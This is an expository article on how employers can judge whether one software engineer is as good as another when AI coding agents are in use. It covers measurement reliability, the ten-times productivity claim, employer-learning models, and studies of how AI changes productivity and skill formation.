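# Judging whether one software engineer is as good as another when both can use AI

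## What it means for one engineer to be as good as another

Employers compare software engineers when they hire, set pay and ask whether a cheaper person could do a more expensive person's job. The comparison has always been hard, because much of what an engineer contributes shows up late or in other people's work. AI tools that write code have made it harder, because employers can no longer tell from finished code how much of it the engineer could have produced alone.

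In an invented example, a company that runs online billing for dental clinics has one opening on its engineering team and two candidates, a senior engineer and a mid-level engineer who would cost less and who works with AI. The company gives each of them three days to add partial refunds to a copy of the billing system. The senior engineer writes most of her code by hand, while the mid-level engineer gives most of his task to an AI tool and checks the output. Both versions run and pass the same automatic tests, and the two colleagues who read them cannot agree on which is better. The company is inclined to conclude that he is as good as she is, and that paying her higher salary would gain it nothing.

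### What the job contains

The refund task tested one part of an engineer's work. Engineers also decide how the parts of a system should fit together before anyone writes code (design or architecture). Afterwards, they find the causes of faults (debugging) and keep the program working as laws, customers and other software change (maintenance). They also answer colleagues' questions and train newcomers.

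Engineers also check each other's code, a practice called code review. An engineer submits a finished set of changes as a pull request. Before the team merges it into the shared code, a colleague reads it, asks questions, and either approves it or sends it back. The ten developers in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) spent about four hours a week on reviews on average, though one spent 45 minutes and another up to ten hours.

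Writing new code takes up less of an engineer's week than outsiders tend to assume. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) asked 484 developers at Microsoft how they had divided their last five working days among sixteen activities. Meetings and other communication took about 12% of the time, coding 11%, debugging 9%, design 6%, and pull requests and review 5%. Only 8% of those invited answered, all at one company and during a security drive in summer 2024, so the exact shares deserve little weight. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports a much higher figure for writing code, 29%, from 21 developers. Part of the gap probably comes from how finely each questionnaire divided the week. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which collects several such studies, cites two industry surveys that put coding at 16% and an observational study of 78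 professionals who spent about 58% of their working time understanding existing programs.

By any of these counts, the company in the example has watched its two engineers do less than half of the job. Hours are a poor measure of value, though, because a design decision made in one afternoon can determine how much repair work a team does for years.

### Coding assistants and agents in late 2026

A coding assistant suggests code to a person who stays in charge of each step, while a coding agent carries out a whole task and returns the result. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Anthropic's Claude Code was the most common tool, used by 39% of developers, ahead of GitHub Copilot at 21% and OpenAI's Codex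 at 16%. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), developers who work with AI use it mainly to generate code in areas they already know (67%) and to debug (61%), while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot the live systems that customers depend on. In the fuller results, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

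### Four claims in one phrase

When the company concludes that he is as good as she is, it could mean that the two did equally well on a sample task. It could mean that their output over a year would be equal, where output is the work an engineer delivers, valued over its whole life, including the later cost of fixing and maintaining it. It could mean that they have equal ability with AI, meaning they would perform equally well on a set of tasks when both use AI tools. Or it could mean that they have equal ability without AI, meaning they would perform equally well on those tasks when the tool fails or is absent. The three-day exercise is direct evidence only of how they did on the sample task, and weaker evidence of the other three.

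Suppose his agent built the refund feature by copying the system's tax calculation into the new code when it could have reused the existing one. The feature works until the tax rules change eight months later, when a colleague corrects the original calculation but misses the copy, and clinics start paying out wrong refunds. The two engineers were equal on the sample, but his work was worse over the year, and the tests would not have shown this. A short sample can also underrate an engineer. Someone who has never seen a billing system may do much worse on a three-day task but catch up within a couple of months.

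The tie also doesn't show how the two would compare if both used AI, because he used an agent and she hardly did. With the same agent, she might have finished in a day and spent the other two looking for problems like the copied calculation. Or she might have gained nothing, if she distrusts what the agent returns and rewrites it all.

An engineer's ability to work without AI matters when the AI fails. If payments stop and none of the agent's proposed repairs works, someone has to read the logs and work out the cause. One engineer may be able to do this and another may not, even if nobody could tell them apart while the agent was working. Some engineers worry about this. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eleven engineers and managers at the bank BNY Mellon, where the main tool was GitHub Copilot. One interviewee said that if you had written most of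 the code yourself, "you'd know exactly where the issue is". A manager feared that newcomers would accept code simply because it works and learn little. These are opinions from one company, and the study did not measure whether engineers who rely on AI get worse at finding faults.

A gap in unaided ability does not always matter. If the billing system seldom breaks and a colleague on call handles the hard failures, the weaker engineer can deliver as much over a year as the stronger one. Two people who debug equally well by hand can also perform very differently once they have agents, because one checks what the agent returns and the other merges it unread. The company pays for output over the year, so the other three comparisons matter to it as evidence about that output or, for ability without AI, as a kind of insurance.

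### Proxies, reliability and validity

Employers can't observe a year's output on the day of the decision, so they use a proxy that is easy to observe, such as a test score or a count of code changes. A proxy can fail in two ways.

A measure can lack reliability, which is the share of the variation in its results that reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance or the choice of task. (The next section gives the formula.) A ranking that changes with the task is weak evidence about the people ranked. If the company had asked for a new invoice layout instead of refunds, for example, one of its two engineers might have won easily.

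A measure can also lack validity, which is how well it tracks what it is meant to measure, here output on the job. An unreliable measure cannot have high validity, because its results depend too much on chance, but a reliable one can still be useless. If the company counts lines of code, for example, one engineer might add about 4,000 lines every month and another about 1,000. The measure is highly reliable, since the order never changes. But the first engineer writes so much because he copies similar code from place to place, and each time a rule changes, his colleagues have to find and edit every copy. The count captures a lasting difference between the two engineers but ranks them in the wrong order.

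Data from firms also show that the amount of code can grow a good deal faster than the work that reaches users. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they took up AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, the lines of code their engineers added rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks that firms finished and put into use did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Review seems to account for much of the difference, since it took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. These results cover whole firms, so they do not prove that code counts misrank individual engineers.

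Asking engineers directly how much AI helps them also has a problem, because the answer can depend on the question. Chen, He and colleagues had survey answers from 2,754 engineers at BNY Mellon on how satisfied they were with Copilot and how much time it saved them. The correlation between the two was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied but said it saved them at most half an hour a week. An employer who used satisfaction to estimate time saved would often be wrong about individual engineers.

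### Who judges, and what they can see

Several people usually have a say in such a decision, and they look at different evidence.

| Who judges | What they see | What they mostly miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, who screens applicants | Résumés, past job titles, sometimes a test score | The quality of code, which many recruiters cannot read |
| Hiring manager, who picks from the shortlist | Interviews, a sample task, references | How the person works over months |
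| Engineering manager, who runs the team | Pull requests, reviews, failures and repairs, colleagues' opinions | How much of a piece of work came from the AI tool, and what another engineer would have done in the same job |
| Executive, who sets budgets and headcount | Salaries, delivery dates, summary counts of activity | Almost everything about individual pieces of work |

One person may fill two or three of these roles in a small company, but in a large one the roles separate, and the executive who could order a replacement across a whole department is often the furthest from the code. That distance makes simple counts attractive. Luo and Guo (2026) surveyed practitioners in February 2026 for *AI-Era Software Developer Productivity and Performance Metrics*. The respondents reported widespread reliance on easily collected measures of volume, but had only moderate confidence that their organisations'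 measures reflect performance when engineers use AI.

Of the four, the engineering manager is best placed to judge an engineer, but only one already on the team. To judge an outsider, the company in the example has the three-day exercise and a résumé. A résumé signals ability only to the extent that able people can produce a good one more easily than others can.

### What pay and job titles reveal

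Other employers presumably had reasons to promote one of these engineers to senior and pay her more, but her pay reflects what they believed about her ability at the time. In the model of employer learning in *Learning and Wage Dynamics* (Farber and Gibbons, 1996), employers start with a guess about a new worker, based partly on schooling, and revise it as they observe performance. Competition between employers keeps pay in line with the current guess, so pay comes to reflect ability only as fast as employers learn about it.

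The theory has a neat test. Researchers sometimes hold a fact about workers that employers lack, such as an old aptitude score. If employers learn on the job, that score should have little connection with pay at the start of a career and a growing one later. Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, put it roughly like this:

effect of the hidden score on pay after *t* years = *b* + *θ*(*t*) × *Φ*

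Here *b* is the initial effect, *Φ* is the additional effect once employers know everything, and *θ*(*t*) is the share of their initial ignorance that they have overcome, which starts at 0 and can rise to 1. In data on 2,976 young American men, scoring one standard deviation higher on a military aptitude test made almost no difference to pay at entry but a difference of about 7% after ten years. Meanwhile, the effect of an extra year of schooling fell from about 8% to about 6%. Employers relied less on schooling to judge people as they saw them work.

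There is some dispute about how fast employers learn how good a worker is. Lange (2007), in *The Speed of Employer Learning*, estimated that their initial errors fall by half within three years. That is quick for his question, which was how much of the reward for schooling could come from signalling, but slow for a company that has to choose an engineer this month.

A more serious difficulty is that gradual learning may not apply to the many software engineers who have degrees. *Beyond Signaling and Human Capital* (Arcidiacono, Bayer and Hizmo, 2010) found that employers learn the ability of high-school graduates gradually but observe that of college graduates almost perfectly from the start. But the ability in question is again the kind that a general aptitude test measures, and two engineers with the same score can differ a great deal in how well they would look after a billing system.

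People's productivity also changes over time. Kahn and Lange (2010), in *Employer Learning, Productivity and the Earnings Distribution*, used twenty years of pay and performance ratings for the managers of one large firm. They agree that the firm knew its people fairly well at the start, but pay and productivity still differed by about 10% of a year's productivity for most of a career, because each person's productivity kept changing and the firm took time to learn of the changes. One explanation they offer is that people move on to new tasks, and success at the old tasks does not fully predict success at the new ones.

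All of this describes employers who can watch the work. The models assume that every employer sees the same record of performance. Kahn and Lange make this assumption to keep their model manageable, but they acknowledge evidence against it. An outside company may see only a job title, which reflects what an earlier employer believed, by its own standards, when it promoted the engineer.

Coding agents have also recently changed the task itself. JetBrains found that 18% of developers used Claude Code in January 2026 and 39% did in the middle of the year. Even at the pace Lange calls quick, employers have had little time to adjust salaries and titles to reflect who works well with such a tool.

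## How much engineers differ and how much evidence a ranking needs

The refund task gave the billing company a single observation of each engineer. How useful that observation is depends on how much engineers usually differ and how much one engineer's performance varies from task to task. On equal tasks, researchers mostly find differences smaller than the tenfold gap that programmers have claimed for half a century between the best of them and the rest. A good part of the difference between two people on one task is also luck that may not recur on the next. If the best engineers were ten times as good as the rest, one task might often be enough to tell a strong engineer from a weak one.

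### The ten-times claim

The claim goes back to an experiment on a different question. In the 1960s many programmers handed in a program and waited for someone else to run it, while newer systems let them work directly at a terminal. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966) compared the two arrangements. Twelve programmers averaging seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. They debugged one program at a terminal and the other with a two-hour wait for every run. Debugging time was measured from when the computer accepted the program without serious format errors until the program handled a standard set of test inputs correctly.

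The terminals saved time, but the differences between programmers were larger than the difference between the systems. The slowest programmer needed 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28:1. For the maze program the debugging ratio was 26:1, and the ratios for writing the two programs were 16:1 and 25:1. When Sackman and colleagues published the work in a journal in 1968, they concluded that employers could save a great deal by detecting low performers. They also admitted that they did not know whether their problems were typical of programming work, a caveat that later writers mostly left out when they repeated the ratio.

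In 1981, Dickey's *Programmer Variability* re-examined the individual times behind the famous 28:1 ratio. The person who took 170 hours had written in machine language, the computer's own low-level instructions, and had waited two hours for each run. The person who took 6 hours had used a higher-level language at a terminal. The ratio therefore reflects differences in languages and computer systems as well as in people, and Dickey put the part due to people at about 5:1. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, found 14:1 among programmers who had debugged under the same conditions, and 9.5:1 after excluding those who had used machine language. Steve McConnell, whose books helped spread the claim, answers in Construx's *Origins of 10X* that more than a tenfold difference remains after allowing for the flaws. It is hardly worth settling who is right, because each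 group had only six people and one slow programmer could change the ratio a lot.

The ratio of best to worst also grows with the number of people compared, even if engineers in larger groups vary no more in speed, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very slow. Suppose an engineer at the 90th percentile works four times as fast as one at the 10th, and working times follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve). The slowest person would then take about 3.5 times as long as the fastest in a group of five, 6 times as long in a group of 12, 15 times in a group of 100 and 27 times in a group of 500.

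How much programmers appear to differ depends on which ones are compared. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) reports that programmers who wrote the same program in Java took between 3.8 and 63 hours, a ratio of 17:1. But the time at the 75th percentile was only 2.55 times the time at the 25th, and the time at the 90th was 3.7 times the median.

### Typical differences on the same task

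Prechelt collected working times from 61 experiments with 614 participants, in which everyone in a group did the same task under roughly the same conditions. He compared typical members of the slower and faster parts of each group so that a few extreme times wouldn't determine the result. A typical member of the slowest quarter took two to three times as long as a typical member of the fastest quarter, and a typical member of the slower half took about twice as long as one from the faster half. The gaps were wider when people wrote a program than when they changed or tried to understand an existing one.

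Most participants were computer science students, and Prechelt thought working programmers, whose training varies more, might differ by more. Some participants also finished early by doing worse work, so the times are only a partial guide to output. Even so, a twofold difference is big for the field. In half of these experiments' comparisons of tools or methods, the slower group took at most 14% longer, after allowing for chance.

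*Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* (Jørgensen, 2023) combines four data sets on 630 developers, mostly professionals. Jørgensen counted only solutions of acceptable quality and defined productivity as one divided by the time a developer took. On average over 21 tasks, a developer at the 90th percentile was about four times as productive as one at the 10th, and the top half was 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half. He also asked 74 developers to imagine a typical team of seven, and they thought its best member would be 4.27 times as productive as its worst.

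An employer paying by the hour for a fixed piece of work should worry more about hiring a poor engineer than about missing a very good one, because the slowest people take far longer than average. The reverse is true of a salaried job, where the hours are fixed and the amount of work done varies. In the imagined team of seven, the best member would do 112% more than the average and the worst would do 41% less. The billing company is hiring for a permanent job, so by Jørgensen's reasoning it has more to gain from finding a very good engineer than from avoiding a bad one. He adds that very good engineers are hard to find, because a very high score is usually partly luck.

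One company's records suggest much wider gaps. Jørgensen summarises a 2012 study in which Bryan analysed twelve years of data on almost 200 programmers who worked on the same application. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, or about ten times as many per person as everyone else. One programmer completed 8.3% of them, roughly sixteen times the average. This may be the best support for the ten-times claim, since it comes from years of real work. But the tasks varied, and some of the programmers did not work on the application full time. Someone who spends one day a week on it will seem a fifth as productive as an equally good colleague who works on nothing else.

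### How much one programmer varies

Most of the early studies timed each person only once or twice, so they could not tell whether a programmer was usually slow or just having a slow day. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (Nichols, 2020) could make that distinction because it used data from a course taught by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, in which everyone wrote the same ten small programs and recorded the time they took. The paper covers the 494 people who completed all ten in C between 2000 and 2006. Most were professionals, though half had less than a year's experience.

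Times on a single exercise varied as widely as in the old studies, with the slowest programmer taking up to 55 times as long as the fastest. But different people were fastest and slowest each time. Nichols ranked all 494 programmers on each exercise and found that a programmer's best and worst ranks were 249 places apart on average, about half the class. All but 12 beat the average time at least once. About half of the variation in times came from differences between programmers, and the other half came from variation in each programmer's own times. In an interview for Changelog's *The 10x developer myth*, Nichols said that anyone who picks out a superior programmer from one or two samples is "probably just chasing noise". Even after ten exercises, he could say with confidence only that the top 5% belonged somewhere in the top 20%.

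Jørgensen analysed the same records with a different statistical model and attributed less of the variation, 37%, to differences within individuals. In a separate group of twenty professionals who had each done five longer tasks, he found 36%. Part of the disagreement probably comes from his use of logarithms, which give very slow results less weight. Under either analysis, between a third and a half of the variation in results on one task does not reflect lasting differences between people.

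Years of experience did not help predict who would be fast. In both groups, the more experienced developers were slightly less productive, although in the smaller group this could easily be chance. Nichols suspects that the best programmers had left programming for management. The tasks were small and came with clear instructions, so people had little chance to use what experience may teach, such as how to design a system that others can maintain.

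### How many tasks a ranking needs

The remedy for luck is to watch more tasks, and a formula gives the number. Let *r* be the reliability of one task, the share of variation due to lasting differences. The figures from Nichols imply an *r* of about 0.5, and those from Jørgensen about 0.63. When an employer averages each person's scores over *n* tasks, the lasting differences stay as they are, while the variation due to luck shrinks to 1/*n* of its size. So

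reliability of the average = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*) = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula. If *r* is 0.5, four tasks give 2/2.5, or 0.8, and nine tasks give 4.5/5, or 0.9. If *r* is only 0.2, four tasks give 0.8/1.6, or 0.5, and the employer needs sixteen to reach 0.8. The 0.2 is illustrative. Ordinary work varies more than course exercises, so its *r* is probably lower than 0.5, but none of these studies measured it.

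| Reliability of one task | 1 task | 4 tasks | 9 tasks | 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

These numbers are easier to judge as the chance of picking the right person. Suppose that ability and luck both follow bell curves, and that an employer compares two engineers drawn at random. The probability that the one with the higher score is really better is

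1/2 + arcsin(√*R*)/π

where *R* is the reliability of the scores. With a reliability of 0.2 the employer picks the better engineer 65% of the time, when a coin would manage 50%. With 0.5 the figure is 75%, with 0.8 it is 85%, and with 0.9 it is 90%. So if the refund task had an *r* of 0.5 and the company simply hired whoever scored higher, it would choose the wrong engineer about one time in four. These figures average over wins of every size, and the risk is smaller after a clear win and larger after a narrow one.

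Two engineers on a shortlist tend to be more alike than a random pair of applicants, because both were chosen for looking good. This lowers *r*, because the differences in ability shrink while the effect of luck stays the same size. If the variance in ability on the shortlist is half that among all applicants, an *r* of 0.5 falls to 0.33, and four tasks give 0.67 instead of 0.8. However, choosing the wrong engineer matters less when the two are similar.

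The tie the billing company saw on one task is weak evidence that the two engineers are equally good. Before the exercise, the company could expect some gap in ability between two engineers it knew nothing about. With an *r* of 0.5, a perfect tie on one task shrinks that expected gap by only about 30%, and perfect ties on nine tasks would shrink it by about 68%.

It is also easy to overcount the tasks, because the formula holds only when luck on one task is unrelated to luck on the next. A job interview with one coding problem is one task, even if three interviewers watch it. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of their differences in taste, but not the effect of the candidate's luck with that problem. A six-month project may contain fifty pieces of work, but it does not count as fifty tasks. If the engineer inherited badly written code or had a client who kept changing his mind, that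 slowed down most of the work.

The differences between engineers still matter. In *The End of the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), Nichols concludes that some programmers "are not inherently exceedingly better than others". That is a fair answer to the ten-times claim, but it could mislead an employer. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) discussed a similar puzzle in baseball, where skill explains much less of what happens in a single turn at bat than people expect. He argued that this percentage is a misleading measure of how much skill matters. A player bats many times in a season, just as an engineer does many tasks in a year. Even with an *r* of 0.2, the average over a hundred independent tasks has a reliability of 0.96. Two engineers who are nearly impossible to tell apart in a week can therefore differ a good deal in what they deliver over a year.

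### Why ordinary work is harder to compare

Nichols could compare his programmers only because they had all written the same programs, which gave him an average time for each program. At work, as he told Changelog, everyone builds something different. An engineering manager who has watched a team for a year therefore doesn't have those hundred tasks in a form that allows the same comparison. When a task takes an engineer four days, usually no one else has done the same task, so the manager has to guess whether four days was fast.

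In *No Silver Bullets*, Flournoy, Lee and Wu (2025) studied cycle time, the time between opening and closing a task in a company's tracking system, for 11,398 people at 216 organisations. Cycle time was only modestly related to how many days a week people coded and how much they collaborated. Most of the variation remained unexplained, both between people and from month to month for the same person. They conclude that a single observation is weak evidence of a person's typical performance, and that a long cycle time may reflect how the team divided up the work or which tasks the person received.

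Managers also do not assign tasks at random. They tend to give the hardest ones to the engineers they trust most, and Nichols expects the best performers to be doing more challenging work. Suppose the billing company hires both engineers, and she would finish any given task in 80% of the time he would need. If her manager gives her tasks that are twice as much work as his, she will take 1.6 days for every day he takes, and he will look much faster in the tracking system. More data will not correct this, because averaging removes luck but her tasks are harder every month. After a hundred tasks, the company would have a very reliable ranking in the wrong order. It could do better by giving both of them a few of the same tasks, or by assigning some work in turn regardless of who seems best at it, though this would duplicate or slow some of the work.

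Teamwork makes individual records even less reliable. Nichols describes a common situation in which a programmer is stuck on a mistake until a passing colleague spots it immediately. The tracking system credits the time saved to the person who was stuck, while the colleague's own task takes a little longer. An engineer who spends every afternoon helping others this way could be the most valuable person on the team and have some of its worst numbers. Bryan's counts of completed tasks may likewise understate the work of people who mainly helped others, and they may overstate the work of people who were given many small jobs.

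### The age of the evidence

All of these measurements predate coding agents. Nichols's exercises date from 2000 to 2006, the studies Jørgensen drew on were all published by 2021, and Flournoy and colleagues used records from 2022. Earlier changes in technology seem to have left the relative differences between programmers much as they were. Jørgensen divided the standard deviation by the average and got 0.58 for the data from the 1960s and 0.55 for his own, although programmers had replaced nearly all their languages and tools in between. But none of those tools could write the whole program, so this stability is weak evidence about whether AI narrows or widens the differences.

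Agents could also change how much an engineer's times vary from task to task. If an agent finishes one task in ten minutes but spends a day going wrong on a similar one, the engineer's times will vary more than they did when the engineer wrote everything by hand. If *r* fell from 0.5 to 0.3, an employer would need ten tasks, instead of four, to reach a reliability of 0.8.

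## Choosing whether to compare engineers with AI or without it

In the refund exercise, one engineer worked mostly by hand while the other gave most of the task to an agent. The billing company could make a fairer comparison by setting the same rule for both. If it bans AI, any difference between their results comes from the engineers and from luck. Allowing AI makes the exercise much more like the job, but each score then depends partly on the agent, and a good agent can hide a real difference between the engineers.

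The most direct evidence on whether AI changes who does better comes from people answering exam questions rather than writing software, and their ranking without AI often differed from their ranking with it. If the same is true of engineers, the company can't simply run whichever exercise is easier.

### Two abilities in each person

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions from a set of 396 in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, and earned ten cents for every correct answer. Each was randomly assigned either GPT-4o, which got 71% of the questions right by itself, or Llama-3.1-8B, which got 39%. People working alone got 55.5%. On average, GPT-4o raised a person's chance of a correct answer by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

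Raw scores are a poor guide to ability here, because some people happened to draw easier questions. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used a model from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every question along with the ability of every person:

probability of a correct answer alone = *f*(*θ* − *β*)

probability of a correct answer with AI = *f*(*κ* − *β* − *γ*)

Here *θ* is a person's ability without AI and *κ* is their ability with it. A question's difficulty is *β* for someone working alone, and *γ* is the change in difficulty when AI is available. The function *f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns ability minus difficulty into the probability of a correct answer, so someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance and someone one point better has a 73% chance. Many people answered each question, some alone and some with AI, which lets the researchers estimate the difficulty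 of the questions separately from the ability of the people.

The researchers then checked whether they needed to separate ability alone from ability with AI. A simpler model with one ability per person was clearly worse at predicting answers they had held back. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54), but three questions measure a person's ability poorly. Among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79), which is probably the better estimate. Even ability alone was not perfectly stable, since people's ability on one set of three questions had a correlation of 0.82 with their ability on another. Ability with AI seems to be a partly separate trait, but less separate than 0.34 suggests.

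The earlier formula for the chance of picking the better of two engineers also applies here, with the correlation in place of √*R*. The better of two randomly chosen people without AI is also better with it 61% of the time if the correlation is 0.34, and 72% of the time if it is 0.64. An employer who knew for certain which of the two was better without AI, and hired that person to work with AI, would therefore choose the wrong person between 28% and 39% of the time.

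AI also narrowed the differences in ability between people, because those who did worst alone gained most. The variance of ability fell from 1.39 without AI to 0.58 with it, which Riedl and Weidmann describe as compressing the skill gap by roughly 59%. But variance is in squared units, so the typical gap between two people shrank by about 35%.

Smaller gaps between engineers are harder to detect. If AI had the same effect on programmers and luck mattered as much as before, the reliability of one task would fall from 0.5 to about 0.3. A comparison with AI is closer to the job, but it may need more than twice as many tasks to be as reliable as one without AI.

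In a further analysis, an extra point of solo ability improved performance less than half as much with AI as without it. But people also differed in their skill at working with AI, which was unrelated to how well they did alone and helped most on questions that the AI tended to get right. People whose messages took account of what information the chatbot had and lacked did better with it, but not alone. Riedl and Weidmann used another language model to score the messages for this, and they acknowledge that they cannot show that such messages caused the better results.

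Exam questions also exaggerate the narrowing, because someone who gets nearly everything right alone has little left to gain. Nobody in the study wrote or repaired software, and both models are old by the standards of late 2026. Asking a chatbot about one question is also very different from leaving an agent to change a billing system for an hour. An employer can conclude from the study that rankings with and without AI may differ, but not how much they differ among engineers.

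### Who gains most from coding tools

Most experiments on programmers have compared a group using AI with a group working without it, so they cannot estimate each person's ability under both conditions. Some still report which programmers gained more from AI.

Early studies tested GitHub Copilot when it only suggested code as a programmer typed. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a web server as quickly as they could. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster, and less experienced developers benefited more.

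*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Each trial gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot before the others. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. At Microsoft, the only company that supplied data on rank and length of service, newer and more junior developers were more likely to start using Copilot and seemed to gain more from it.

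In all three companies, 30% to 40% of the developers with access to Copilot never tried it. An employer who allows AI in a comparison without requiring it is therefore also measuring who chooses to use it. Nine in ten engineers now use agents every week, so far fewer would ignore AI, but they still differ in how much work they give it.

The Copilot results fit a simple argument that AI narrows gaps between engineers. A weaker engineer loses time on things a tool can supply, such as the right command or an example of how a library works. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study about junior developers, offers some support for this. In 12 of its 13 accounts, juniors no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose. AI can also let people do work they could not do before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026)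 surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 36.9% described work of this kind.

The same interviews support the opposite argument. Juniors still asked senior colleagues about project conventions, business rules and system design. If agents write most of the code, decisions about these matters become a larger part of the job, and engineers who make them well have a larger advantage. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) lists an earlier study in which developers took about half as long with AI, but less experienced developers gained less. Cui and colleagues cite research outside software in which the most productive entrepreneurs benefited most.

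Whether a gap has narrowed also depends on how one measures it. Suppose that without AI the senior engineer at the billing company would complete ten tasks a month and the mid-level engineer six. With AI, she completes 30% more, or 13, and he completes 40% more, or 8.4. The ratio of her output to his has fallen from 1.67 to 1.55, but the difference has grown from 4 tasks a month to 4.6. If the company values every task equally, the case for paying her more has become slightly stronger.

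Much of the evidence that AI narrows the gap between engineers comes from randomised trials. But those trials tested a tool that completed lines of code, and different people may do well at supervising an agent. The evidence that AI widens the gap is thinner and rests largely on interviews and scattered results. Neither is enough to predict whether the gap between two particular engineers will shrink when both get agents.

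### What programmers learn when AI does the work

An engineer's ability without AI can also depend on how they use AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4o chat assistant for help, and the assistant was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

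The group with AI scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them more. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task.

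Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
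| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or repair their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may have asked better questions. Still, the people who had the assistant write everything worked almost the same way as those who scored 86%, but didn't ask about the code afterward. An employer who saw only the finished code could not have told the two groups apart.

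The effect does not seem to be limited to beginners, since the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior in its own summary of the study.

The experiment took about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the result is not evidence that the difference would last or that engineers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which require even less thought from the user. Most people interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* also felt they learned less deeply with AI, and one said that "sometimes it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well".

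A comparison without AI can go out of date. Suppose a company hires two engineers who are equally good at debugging by hand, and both have an AI agent fix their bugs for a year. If one reads every fix and asks why it works while the other only checks that the tests pass, they may no longer be equally good at debugging when the agent can't fix a bug.

### Why work without AI is becoming hard to observe

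For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

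The slowdown is out of date because it was measured with the tools of February to June 2025. It also applied to developers who knew their own code extremely well. The trial was not meant to rank developers. Each of them did about fifteen tasks, roughly half with AI and half without, which is too few to learn much about how AI affected any one person.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, the estimated change in time per task with AI was −18% (confidence interval −38% to +9%). For the 47 new developers, it was −4% (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero.

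METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

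Withholding tasks in this way hides the largest gains. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on six and 60% on the other four. If the developer submits only the six, the measured saving is 5%, although the average over all ten is 27%.

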